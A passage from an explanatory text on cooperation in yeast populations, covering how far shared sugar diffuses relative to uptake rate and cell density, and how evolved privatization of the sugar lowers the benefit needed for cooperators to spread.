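According to *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations*, the distance sugar travels grows with the square root of its diffusion rate and shrinks with the square root of the rate at which cells absorb it. Cells packed four times as densely would absorb sugar four times as fast, halving the distance. In expanding colonies, sugar concentrations change over a few hundred micrometres, or dozens of cell widths. A yeast cell thus plays with many more partners than a player on an 8-neighbour lattice, which in simulations with moving players made it harder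 for small groups of cooperators to grow.

Cells can also change how much they share. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, yeast cooperators became more common over about 200 generations, probably because they had evolved to keep more of the sugar they produced. In the example above, keeping 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, with each neighbour still getting 5 per cent, would lower the required benefit from about 17 times the cost to 10 times.
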